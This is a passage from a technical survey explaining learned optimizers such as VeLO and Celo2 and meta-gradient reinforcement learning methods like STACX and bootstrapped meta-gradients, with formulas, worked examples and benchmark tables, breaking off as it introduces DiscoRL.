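Meta-training a learned optimizer is practical only on small models, because the outer loop repeats the inner training run many thousands of times. The optimizer then has to work on much larger models. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to achieve this by meta-training one optimizer on a huge variety of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, meta-trained theirs on four tiny image tasks in 4.5 GPU-hours, and left people to make many of the decisions that VeLO had learned.

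### How VeLO computes an update

Metz and colleagues designed VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer, to train any neural network without tuning. One tiny network applied to every weight is too limited for this, because different layers and tasks need different updates. A larger network would have to run for every weight at every step, which would be slow.

VeLO therefore works on two levels. A model's weights come in tensors, such as the matrix that connects one layer to the next, and a model has far fewer tensors than weights. An LSTM with 512 units runs once for each tensor. A much smaller network, with two hidden layers of four units, runs once for each weight. The LSTM generates the weights of the small network, which can then behave differently in every tensor and still be fast. It does so by blending a bank of meta-learned networks:

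$$W_l = \sum_k c_{l,k}\, W^{(k)}.$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights of the $k$-th network in the bank, $c_{l,k}$ is a coefficient that the LSTM outputs for tensor $l$, and $W_l$ holds the weights of the resulting small network. The LSTM also outputs a number that scales the step size for the whole tensor.

The small network receives a weight's value and gradient, along with running averages of past gradients and their squares. The LSTM receives summary statistics for the tensor, the recent course of the training loss, and the share of training that remains. To supply this last input, the user must declare the total number of steps $T$ in advance. At step $t$ the LSTM receives

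$$\tanh\bigl(10\,(t/T - q)\bigr)$$

for nine values of $q$ between 0.03 and 1.1. Each of these numbers turns from negative to positive when training passes the fraction $q$, so VeLO can act differently at different stages. Metz and colleagues found that it raised the step size quickly at the start of training and lowered it gradually afterwards, although nobody had programmed a schedule.

On a TPU, VeLO takes about 1.6 nanoseconds per weight at each step, 46 times as long as SGD. In a large model, though, the forward and backward passes take far longer than the optimizer. Metz and colleagues estimate that VeLO would add roughly 2% to the compute needed to train PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. In their own experiments, the overhead ranged from almost nothing to 100%, depending on the model and the software.

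### Four thousand TPU-months

No ready-made collection of training tasks exists, so Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generates them. It picks a type of model, a dataset, a loss function, a width, a depth and an activation function. The models include image classifiers, autoencoders, small language models and other learned optimizers. The program then modifies some tasks at random, for example by delaying the gradients or lowering the numerical precision. It can also rescale the weights, as Lv and colleagues had done.

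The tasks were small, with at most 128 units per layer in fully connected networks and at most eight layers in language transformers. Running times still varied by a factor of more than 1,000, so Metz and colleagues trained other networks to predict a task's running time from its description, and sampled fast tasks more often.

The outer loss was the training loss at the end of each run, whereas earlier learned optimizers had mostly used the average over the run. Targeting the final loss led to better final models, but the training loss can stall or even rise for part of a run before dropping sharply near the end. Metz and colleagues estimated the meta-gradient by evolution strategies on complete runs, which at first lasted 200 to 20,000 steps and later up to 200,000.

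Losses from different tasks are on different scales, so a plain average of the meta-gradients would favour the tasks with the largest meta-gradients. VeLO's outer loop therefore rescales each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging. The outer loop then no longer minimizes a well-defined total loss, but Metz and colleagues say this worked well in practice. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips around the world, and each update drew on 10,000 to 40,000 tasks.

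### Speed-ups on small tasks

The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. For each task, Metz and colleagues ran VeLO for 10,000 steps and counted how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to reach the same training loss. By this measure, VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. The comparison doesn't account for the extra time each VeLO update takes.

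A single run of VeLO also beat NAdamW, a flexible variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, even when NAdamW used the best of 1,000 combinations of settings for each task. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of six larger tasks from a benchmark by the consortium MLCommons.

VeLO also did well on some kinds of models that meta-training had not included, such as networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. On a network that predicts crystal energies, VeLO reached a lower loss in 46,000 steps than the tuned baseline did in 184,000.

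### Failures on large models and long runs

Metz and colleagues report that VeLO's advantage shrinks or disappears on models with more than roughly 500 million weights. Only a few meta-training tasks used models even 5% that size. In their tests on vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, VeLO matched or beat a heavily tuned Adam on the smaller versions but fell behind on those with about 300 million and 650 million weights.

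Many language model runs diverged at a smaller size, 100 million weights, because the numbers inside the model kept growing until they exceeded the available precision. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, fixed this but added a setting that the user has to choose. With weight decay, VeLO beat Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, with small batches but not with very large ones.

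The largest test was a single run in which VeLO trained a language model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of text. Training was unstable even with weight decay. VeLO did worse at each step than an untuned Adafactor, although VeLO's batches were four times as large.

VeLO also had trouble with long runs. On the crystal network, its results became worse in absolute terms when it ran for 200,000 steps or more, the limit of its meta-training. It also performed poorly when continuing a finished run, because during meta-training it had always started from random weights and had never gone past the declared number of steps. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, VeLO did worse than Adam at training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When the gradients came from evolution strategies, the robot learned only to stand still.

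### The amortization argument

Nobody would spend 4,000 TPU-months to train one small network faster. Metz and colleagues justify the compute by amortization: VeLO needs meta-training only once, and every later user saves time. Suppose meta-training takes compute $C$ and an ordinary run takes $c$. If a user of a hand-designed optimizer needs $k$ runs to tune it, and VeLO is $r$ times as fast with no tuning, then the number of tasks needed to recover the compute is

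$$N = \frac{C}{c\,(k - 1/r)}.$$

VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours. If each task normally takes one TPU-hour, a fourfold speed-up alone would save that much compute after about 3.9 million runs. If VeLO also replaces a sweep over 15 learning rates, about 200,000 tasks are enough. For large models, with the same speed-up and no tuning to save, six runs that normally take 1,000 TPU-months each would be enough. But VeLO has failed on large models, so the savings would have to come from a very large number of small ones.

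The argument also applies only to new tasks. Rezk and colleagues point out that the tasks in the meta-training set already have good solutions by the time meta-training ends, so a speed-up there saves nothing. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings on four workloads from a later version of the MLCommons benchmark: image classification on ImageNet, predicting the properties of molecules (OGBG), predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), and reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI). Because the hand-designed optimizers were not tuned for each workload, $k$ is 1, and VeLO can save compute only by being faster.

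For each workload, they set a target equal to the best median result that any of the optimizers had reached after 75% of the allowed time. They then recorded which optimizers reached the target before time ran out:

| Optimizer | Training targets reached (of 4) | Validation targets reached (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 2 |
| NAdam | 1 | 0 |
| SGD with momentum (two versions) | 0 | 0 |
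| VeLO | 1 | 3 |
| VeLO, declared steps cut to 75% | 1 | 3 |

VeLO was meta-trained to minimize training loss, but default Adam did much better on that measure. After a fixed number of steps on ImageNet, VeLO's training loss was 0.105 and Adam's was 0.047. VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task, where it also had the highest validation loss.

VeLO did better on validation data, and it was the only optimizer to reach the validation targets for molecules and scans. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of these workloads overfit, so an optimizer that lowers the training loss less effectively and completes fewer steps in the same time gets the benefit of early stopping. This may not be the whole explanation, because the benchmark records when an optimizer reaches the target, and Adam would have received credit if it had reached the target before overfitting.

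The number of steps declared to VeLO also affected its results. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but not the one for advertisements. With 75% of that number, it reached the advertisements target but not the molecules one. Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO has a sensitive hyperparameter after all. However, Adam's default schedule in the same test also needs a total number of steps, so VeLO is no worse in this respect.

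Four workloads are too few to settle how VeLO compares with Adam in general, but they weaken the amortization argument, because the large speed-ups on VeLOdrome did not carry over to tasks less like those in meta-training. If the speed-up $r$ is 1 and Adam's default settings work without tuning, the denominator in the formula is zero, and VeLO never recovers the compute used for meta-training.

### The Celo2 algorithm

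Celo, the predecessor of Celo2, needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. It learned both an update rule and a step-size schedule, but it did not work on large models, which Moudgil and colleagues blame on the learned schedule. Celo2 learns only the direction of the update, and the user sets the step size, as with Adam.

For a weight matrix $W$, one step of Celo2 works as follows:

1. The optimizer updates its running averages. For every weight it keeps three averages of past gradients, with different memory lengths, and one of their squares. It also keeps averages of the squared gradients for each row and column, as Adafactor does.
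2. It builds a list of inputs for each weight from the gradient, the weight's value and these averages, and rescales each input across the matrix to a typical size of one.
3. A small network with two hidden layers of eight units turns each list into one number. Together these numbers form a proposed update $D$. The same network handles every weight.
4. The Newton–Schulz procedure turns $D$ into a nearly orthogonal matrix $O$.
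5. The optimizer divides $O$ by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry, and takes a step with learning rate $\eta_t$ and weight decay $\alpha$:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{O}{\operatorname{rms}(O)} + \alpha W_t\right).$$

The fourth step comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024 that applies the procedure to momentum. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and the amounts are its singular values. In a typical update, a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Newton–Schulz makes them nearly equal without calculating them explicitly. It first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds one, and then repeats a calculation that changes each singular value $\sigma$ to

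$$3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5.$$

Suppose an update is ten times as strong in one direction as in the other. After scaling, the singular values are 0.995 and 0.0995. The first round changes them to 0.70 and 0.34, and after five rounds they are 0.70 and 0.71, so the update is about equally strong in both directions.

The last two steps discard much of what the network produces, so doubling $D$ or making one of its directions stronger than another does not change the update. Unlike the LSTM optimizer of 2016, this optimizer therefore cannot take far too large a step on an unfamiliar model unless the user sets the learning rate too high.

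### From 8×8 images to a language model

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained this network on small fully connected classifiers for four image datasets, with every image shrunk to 8×8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They used persistent evolution strategies with 50-step segments, and the outer loss was the average training loss over the run.

They then tried Celo2 on language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights. The largest follows the design of a small version of GPT-3 and is, by their count, about a million times larger than the meta-training tasks. Celo2 stayed stable at all three sizes and reached a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO. AdamW was a strong baseline because the search for its settings drew on earlier work with larger computing budgets.

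Celo2 also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as its longest meta-training run. It reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps, although VeLO's meta-training included vision transformers and small ImageNet images. On three Atari games, Celo2 roughly matched a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score.

These results show that a learned rule can transfer across an enormous difference in size if it has little control over the size of its steps. In exchange, the user has to do more of the work:

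| Decision | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | learned, differs between tensors | a person sweeps seven values |
| Schedule | learned, from the declared number of steps | hand-designed: linear warm-up, then cosine decay |
| Weight decay | none at first, later added by hand for language models | a person tries three values for language models |
| Relative strength of directions in a matrix | learned | equalized by Newton–Schulz |
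| One-dimensional parameters, such as biases | learned | AdamW |
| Meta-training | about 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours |

In the language-model experiments, AdamW also updates the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The best learning rate for Celo2 fell from 0.000464 at 30 million weights to 0.0002 at 124 million and 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, so a developer would still need the sweeps or scaling laws that hand-designed optimizers require.

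### How much the learned part contributes

Celo2 uses a learned rule and orthogonalization, while AdamW uses neither, so beating AdamW does not show that the learned rule is better. Muon is a cleaner comparison because it also orthogonalizes. Moudgil and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight model with Muon and with a version of Celo2 that differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing the output of its learned network instead of momentum.

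Celo2 had a lower validation loss than Muon for most of the run, but their final losses were 3.35588 and 3.35636. Moudgil and colleagues report a single final loss for each, and a gap of 0.0005 is too small to show that either is better. The standard version of Celo2, which uses a different step scale for matrices, had a higher final loss than Muon, 3.36785. The learned network receives three kinds of momentum as inputs, so it could match Muon by passing on a blend of them.

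A simpler version, Celo2-base, applies the learned network to every parameter without Newton–Schulz orthogonalization or AdamW, though it still normalizes the size of the update. It trained the 124-million-weight model stably, so the transfer does not depend on orthogonalization. Adding orthogonalization lowered the loss, and adding AdamW for one-dimensional parameters lowered it further. Both helped even when Moudgil and colleagues added them after meta-training, and helped more when meta-training included them.

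They also changed one part of Celo2-base at a time, repeated the meta-training where necessary, and tested each version on the 30-million-weight language model:

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| No random rescaling of weights in meta-training | 4.417 |
| Four hidden units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
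| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude | 3.900 |
| Longer memory for squared gradients (0.999 instead of 0.95) | 3.893 |

All of these choices matter far more than the final difference between Celo2 and Muon, though the model here is smaller. Random rescaling has the largest effect. It multiplies a task's weights by a factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so the network has to learn a rule that works at any scale. Normalization helps only if it is used during meta-training. Otherwise the network learns to control the size of its steps, then loses that control when the user adds normalization on a new model.

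The ablations also qualify the claim that Celo2 learned from tiny images alone. The network's weights came from image tasks, but Moudgil and colleagues chose the memory length for squared gradients because it worked best on language models, and they compared the other design choices on a language model too. In effect, they ran a further outer loop by hand on the kind of task they cared about. They could do this because one round of meta-training takes only a few hours, whereas a single round for VeLO took four weeks on thousands of chips.

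### Longer training for the learned rule

If the network in Celo2 does little better than momentum, better meta-training might help. Huang and colleagues designed efficient long-horizon learning (ELO) to improve meta-training. ELO resumes some runs from saved states and has the learned optimizer first imitate a hand-designed one, called the expert.

ELO keeps one saved state, called the resume buffer, and starts each new run from it with probability 0.8. On average, four resumed runs follow each fresh start, and each can continue from where the last one did best. When this probability was set to 0.9, some runs got as far as step 91,221, compared with step 5,153 at 0.1.

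The imitation loss has separate terms for the direction and size of an update. If the expert proposes $u_E$ and the learned optimizer proposes $u_O$, it is

$$0.7\,\bigl(1 - \cos(u_E, u_O)\bigr) + 0.3\,\bigl|\,\|u_E\| - \|u_O\|\,\bigr|.$$

At first, the outer loss consists only of this term. By the end of meta-training, it is the task's own loss, so the learned optimizer can improve on the expert it imitated. Muon was the best expert for Celo2, but Adam was better for an older learned optimizer that treats each weight separately and cannot easily imitate an operation on whole matrices.

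ELO raised the meta-training time of Celo2 from 5 hours 11 minutes to 6 hours 25 minutes on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The meta-training tasks again used four 8×8 image datasets. On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, Muon and the original Celo2. At 1.3 billion weights and about 10 billion tokens, Celo2 with ELO still did much better than the original, but Muon had the lowest loss.

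The image results were more modest. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |
| Older learned optimizer | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| Older learned optimizer with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |

ELO helped the older optimizer most, raising its accuracy on the vision transformer by 43 points. Celo2 already worked well and gained less than one point on either network. The learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation than AdamW to avoid overfitting, so Huang and colleagues tuned the augmentation separately for each method. The image comparison did not include Muon.

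The loss to Muon at 1.3 billion weights fits the pattern seen with VeLO, where a learned optimizer's advantage fades as models grow. Huang and colleagues say their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They expect that meta-training on larger tasks and adjusting the step size to the model's width would help, but they have tested neither with ELO. Belilovsky co-wrote both the ELO and Celo2 papers, so these experiments are not an independent check on Celo2, as Rezk and colleagues' tests were for VeLO.

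### Use in practice

Celo2 also takes more memory and time than Adam. Adam stores two running averages for each weight, and Celo2 stores four, plus a little extra for rows and columns. With 32-bit numbers, a model of 1.3 billion weights and its optimizer state take about 16 gigabytes with Adam and 26 with Celo2. Orthogonalization, which Muon also requires, makes training take about 1.3 times as long. Celo2-base runs as fast as Adam.

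A developer who switched from Muon would thus need more memory to run a learned rule that has matched or slightly beaten Muon on small models but lost to it on the largest one tested. Moudgil and colleagues write that learned optimizers have seen "limited practical adoption", and Huang and colleagues call hand-designed optimizers the dominant choice in practice. Neither paper names a laboratory that uses a learned optimizer to train its production models. Moudgil and colleagues hope that later versions of Celo2 will be good enough to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on.

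## Reinforcement learning agents that tune themselves

A learned optimizer needs many meta-training runs before anyone can use it. In reinforcement learning, researchers have also used meta-gradients within a single run to adjust an agent's hyperparameters while it learns. The agent has to benefit from each adjustment in that same run, so most of these methods choose adjustments based on their effect after only one update.

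### Returns, discounting and bootstrapping

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game, and collecting rewards. Its policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the policy earns more reward. The return adds up the rewards still to come:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

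The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 61% at $\gamma = 0.995$. A low discount factor often speeds up learning but can lead to a short-sighted policy.

Most agents also train a value function $v_\theta(s)$, which estimates the return from state $s$. The agent can then count a few observed rewards and use the estimate for the rest, a shortcut known as bootstrapping. A second hyperparameter, $\lambda$, controls how much it does so:

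$$g = R + \gamma\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s') + \lambda\,g'\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $g'$ is the return calculated from there. With $\lambda = 0$ the agent relies on its estimate for the next state, and with $\lambda = 1$ it uses the observed rewards as far as they go.

### One update, scored on the next batch

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, treat $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as meta-parameters $z$. The agent updates its weights on one batch of experience $\tau$:

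$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, z).$$

For the value function, the update moves the estimate towards the return, and $z$ affects the update by changing that return:

$$f = \eta\,\bigl(g_z(\tau) - v_\theta(s)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta v_\theta(s), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = \eta\,\frac{\partial g_z(\tau)}{\partial z}\,\nabla_\theta v_\theta(s).$$

The agent then measures the outer loss $V$ of the new weights on the next batch, $\tau'$. The chain rule across the update gives

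$$\frac{dV(\theta', \tau')}{dz} = \frac{\partial V(\theta', \tau')}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial f(\tau, \theta, z)}{\partial z}.$$

The full unrolled sum also includes the effects of earlier values of $z$ on the old weights. Xu and colleagues replace the matrix that carries those effects forward with a single number that makes them fade, and they set that number to zero in their main experiments. The horizon is then one update, as in the online learning-rate rule.

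Suppose the agent values a state at 1. Each visit gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 2. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the return is 2, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 1.1. The derivative of the new estimate with respect to $\gamma$ is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The outer loss is the squared error on the next batch, calculated with a fixed discount factor of 1. The return is then 3 and the error is 1.9. The meta-gradient is $-2 \times 1.9 \times 0.2 = -0.76$, and an outer step of size 0.1 raises $\gamma$ to 0.576.

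When the agent must also choose actions, the outer loss is lower for weights that make the better-than-expected actions in the second batch more likely. The two batches can then swap roles, so tuning requires no extra experience.

### Atari with and without meta-gradients

Xu and colleagues added this rule to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. They trained it separately on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. The table gives the median score on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Test games began either from a position in a human's game or after a random number of idle steps. Where the agent adjusted $\gamma$, the column heading gives the fixed $\gamma$ used in the outer loss.

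| Adjusted during training | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4 | 211.9 | 191.8 | 257.1 |
| $\lambda$ | 156.6 | 214.2 | 185.5 | 246.5 |
| $\gamma$ | 233.2 | 267.9 | 280.9 | 275.5 |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 221.6 | 292.9 | 242.6 | 287.6 |

Adjusting $\gamma$ raised the score in every column. Adjusting $\lambda$ as well helped only with 0.995 in the outer loss.

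A sweep over four fixed discount factors produced much of the same improvement. With idle starts, changing $\gamma$ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the baseline by 65 points, while adjusting both meta-parameters added another 30. The sweep also served to find a good $\gamma$ for the outer loss.

Xu and colleagues also feed the current $\gamma$ into both networks, because the value function estimates the wrong return when $\gamma$ changes. Without this input, the score for adjusting $\gamma$ fell from 267.9% to 183%, below the baseline. The meta-gradient also slowed the agent from about 20,000 environment steps per second to 13,000, so the same number of steps took about 1.5 times as long.

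### The self-tuning actor-critic

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to all the differentiable hyperparameters in IMPALA's loss. Its agent, STAC, adjusts $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the weights on three parts of the loss, which improve the policy, train the value predictions, and keep the policy random enough to explore.

The sixth meta-parameter required a relaxation. IMPALA collects experience with slightly outdated copies of the policy, so it reweights each action by $r$, the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to that under the old one. It caps $r$ at 1 to limit noise, but a cap gives the outer loop little to differentiate. STAC uses a blend of the capped and uncapped ratios:

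$$\rho = \alpha\,\min(1, r) + (1-\alpha)\,r.$$

For a ratio of 3 and $\alpha = 0.9$, the weight is 1.2. In most games, $\alpha$ stayed near 1 early in training and fell towards the end.

A larger agent, STACX, adds two auxiliary policies, each with its own value function and six meta-parameters. With the main policy's six, that makes 18. The auxiliary policies never choose actions, but they share layers with the main policy, and the outer loop tunes their losses so that training the shared layers on them helps the main policy.

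STACX reached a median of 364% on the 57 Atari games, compared with 243% for IMPALA. Part of this gain came from the auxiliary tasks, which also helped without self-tuning. On simulated robot control, where the maximum score is 1,000, self-tuning raised the average from 217 to 389 when the agent received measurements such as joint positions, and from 108 to 202 when it received images. The self-tuning agent still could not solve the hardest tasks, such as controlling a humanoid.

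Scores generally rose as Zahavy and colleagues let the agent adjust more of the six kinds of meta-parameter, but some additions lowered them. Giving the two uses of $\rho$ in the algorithm separate blending coefficients lowered the median to 353%, and adjusting the cap lowered it to 301%. Adjusting $\gamma$ alone changed the baseline from 243% to 240%. Feeding $\gamma$ into the networks, which had been essential for Xu and colleagues, reduced STACX's score to about 307%. With three runs per game, the smaller differences may be noise.

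Self-tuning lengthened an Atari run from 70 to 71 minutes on TPUs and from 105 to 129 minutes on a machine with a GPU.

### Why the outer loss needs fixed settings

The outer loss in both methods has its own discount factor and other settings, which a person chooses and the agent cannot change. If the outer loss in the value-estimation example used the adjustable $\gamma$ instead, the return on the second batch would be $1 + 2\gamma$ and the new estimate $1 + 0.2\gamma$, so the loss would be $(1.8\gamma)^2$. The outer loop would then lower $\gamma$ to zero, where the agent predicts the next reward perfectly and ignores everything after it. With the outer discount factor fixed at 1, the loss is $(2 - 0.2\gamma)^2$ and the outer loop raises $\gamma$.

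Self-tuning therefore replaces one set of hyperparameters with another. In STACX, the main policy's discount factor converged to 0.995, the value set in the outer loss, while the auxiliary tasks' discount factors moved to lower values. The new hyperparameters seem easier to choose, however. Zahavy and colleagues varied the discount factor and the value-loss weight in five games, changing them in the outer loss for STACX and directly for IMPALA. STACX did better in 72% of the discount-factor comparisons and 80% of the value-weight comparisons.

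A poor choice of outer loss can still ruin the result. In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a grid world with two items, one worth $+1$ and the other $-1$, whose values swapped every 100,000 steps. The agent adjusted how strongly its loss encouraged random actions. This worked when the outer loss also rewarded randomness. Without that reward, the policy became too greedy to detect the swaps, because exploring usually reduces reward at first and increases it only later.

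The choice of data for the outer loss also matters. STAC's published pseudocode computes this loss on the same batch that produced the update. Xu and colleagues had warned that reusing samples this way can cause problems in random environments, because the noise in the update is then correlated with the noise in its evaluation.

### Looking further ahead adds noise

A horizon of one update leads to short-horizon bias here too. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, tested longer horizons on the game Snake, played on a 12×12 grid. Starting from its current weights, the agent made $n$ trial updates, differentiated through all of them, and kept only the first, so the horizon affected the meta-parameters but not how the agent used its training data.

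| Updates looked ahead | Final return (spread over three runs) | Noise in the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None, fixed hyperparameters | 67 (3) | – |
| 1 | 85 (28) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 (15) | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 (7) | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 (9) | 23.5 |
| Mixture of 1 to 3 | 115 (2) | 1.7 |
| Mixture of 1 to 5 | 113 (12) | 2.6 |

The noise column gives the standard deviation relative to the one-update case. At ten updates it is 23.5, so an agent would have to average about 550 estimates to return to the one-update noise level. The gradient may also be larger when it includes more updates, so the loss of accuracy is probably smaller than the increase in noise.

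A simpler experiment shows that noise limits the usefulness of longer horizons. The task was to predict value in a chain of ten states, where the rewards alternated between a small reliable one and a random one averaging zero. Each state had its own discount factor, and the best solution was to cut off the return at the random rewards. Bonnet and colleagues averaged 256 meta-gradients at every step, which is practical only in a toy problem. This removed most of the noise, and learning was then faster with the longer horizons.

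Their remedy, shown in the last two rows of the table, combines the meta-gradients for every horizon up to $n$ and gives more weight to the shorter ones. For $n = 3$ the weights are about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. On Snake, the mixture did as well as the three-update horizon with well under half the noise, though three runs are a small sample for comparing returns.

### The effect of the policy on its own data

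Supervised training uses the same dataset whatever the learning rate. In reinforcement learning, a change in $z$ alters the policy, and the new policy collects different experience for later updates. If the meta-gradient treats that experience as fixed, it misses part of the effect of $z$. A setting that encourages exploration, for example, would get no credit for leading the agent to a reward it then learns from.

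Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, point out that most algorithms leave out the necessary correction, including those of Xu and colleagues and Flennerhag and colleagues. For a return $R$ that the agent earns after $k$ updates, the missing term is

$$\Bigl(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{d\theta_j}{dz}\,\nabla_{\theta_j} \log p(D_j; \theta_j)\Bigr)\,R.$$

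Here $D_j$ is the batch collected with weights $\theta_j$, and $p$ is its probability under the policy at that time. The term credits $z$ for making batches that led to high returns more likely. It is zero with one update, because the agent collected the only earlier batch before $z$ had any effect. Omitting this term therefore adds bias only when the gradient runs through two or more updates, which is also when noise becomes a problem.

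The correction also adds noise. It sums contributions from every episode in the batch, so its variance grows with batch size, whereas a larger batch ordinarily makes a gradient more accurate. Vuorio and colleagues suggest multiplying the correction by a number below one, which reduces the noise but leaves some bias. When the agent differentiates through only part of a run, the correction does not always reduce the bias, but in their experiments it led to better final settings. At some point the corrected gradient became noisier than an estimate from evolution strategies. None of the estimators they compared over long horizons was good enough to train complex meta-parameters.

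They also found that a popular attempt to improve meta-gradients makes them worse by adding bias. Several methods use special estimators to compute the second derivatives in the meta-gradient for the expected return over all possible experience. But the agent's step uses only the batch it actually collected, so plain backpropagation through that step gives the right second derivatives.

### Bootstrapped meta-gradients

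Flennerhag and colleagues proposed a way to look further ahead without differentiating through more updates. The agent makes $K$ updates with its current meta-parameters, giving weights $\theta_K(z)$. It then continues for $L$ more updates to reach a target $\tilde\theta$. The outer loop holds the target fixed and changes $z$ so that the first $K$ updates would have ended closer to it:

$$z \leftarrow z - \beta\,\nabla_z\, d\bigl(\tilde\theta,\, \theta_K(z)\bigr).$$

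The distance $d$ usually compares the action probabilities of the two policies, because a small change in weights can alter a policy a lot or hardly at all.

In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves the weight from 1 to 0.9, and a second gives a target of 0.81. If $d$ is the squared difference between the weight after the first update and the target, its derivative with respect to the learning rate is $-0.18$. With ten further updates instead of one, the target is 0.31 and the derivative is $-1.17$, a much stronger push towards a higher rate. In both cases the agent differentiates through only the first update.

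The last of the $L$ updates uses an ordinary loss with fixed settings. Without this update, the target would depend entirely on the rule being tuned, and Flennerhag and colleagues found that training could then break down. The target also reflects only where the current settings lead, so it cannot indicate whether different settings would eventually lead somewhere better.

On the 57 Atari games, they changed only the outer loop of STACX, which had a median score of about 350% in their version. With $L = 1$ and the same data, the median rose to about 500%. Comparing value estimates as well as policies raised it to 520%. Setting $L = 4$, with extra stored experience and a small change to gradient clipping, raised it to 610%. They attribute about 45% of the total gain to using RMSprop for the target's gradient step, 25% to the choice of distance, and only about 30% to looking further ahead,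 so the better-behaved outer loss mattered more than the longer horizon. These scores were records for agents that do not plan with a model of the game, but MuZero, which does, had already reached 731% with the same number of frames.

Bootstrapping can also tune settings that do not appear in the loss, such as how often the agent takes a random action. In the grid world, an agent that adjusted this probability did much better than one with the best fixed value.

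### Recent uses

*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) still uses the one-update rule, applying it to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. Such an agent must balance imitating the recorded actions against choosing actions with higher estimated value, and the best balance can change during training. The method adjusts the balance by differentiating through a trial update. It needs no sampling correction because the policy cannot affect the recorded data.

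On 15 tasks, this raised the average score of the algorithm TD3+BC from 61.2 to 83.0 and that of IQL from 69.3 to 73.5. The IQL result isolates the effect of meta-gradients better, because the TD3+BC version also splits the policy in two, with one part choosing actions and the other supplying the actions for bootstrapping. The outer loss again required careful design. When Cho and colleagues scored trial updates only by the change in estimated value, the TD3+BC average was 78.8 instead of 83.0.

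*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) uses meta-gradients over several updates to train a second network that generates prediction tasks for a trading agent. It reports higher returns than its baselines on four stock indices.

Both papers tune parts of an algorithm that people designed. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) had already extended meta-gradients to the agent's learning target, which an LSTM produces from rewards, discounts and value estimates. DiscoRL goes further and learns an entire update rule from many agents.

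## DiscoRL: learning a reinforcement learning rule from many agents

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a neural network that replaces an agent's update rule and is meta-trained on agents in toy worlds. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind extended the approach to complex video games and called the result DiscoRL.

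### Learned Policy Gradient

An ordinary actor-critic agent predicts the return, and its designers decide how the policy should use this prediction. With LPG, the agent instead outputs a vector $y_\theta(s)$ for each state $s$, alongside the usual policy $\pi_\theta$. The vector contains 30 positive numbers that add up to one, and nobody decides in advance what they mean.

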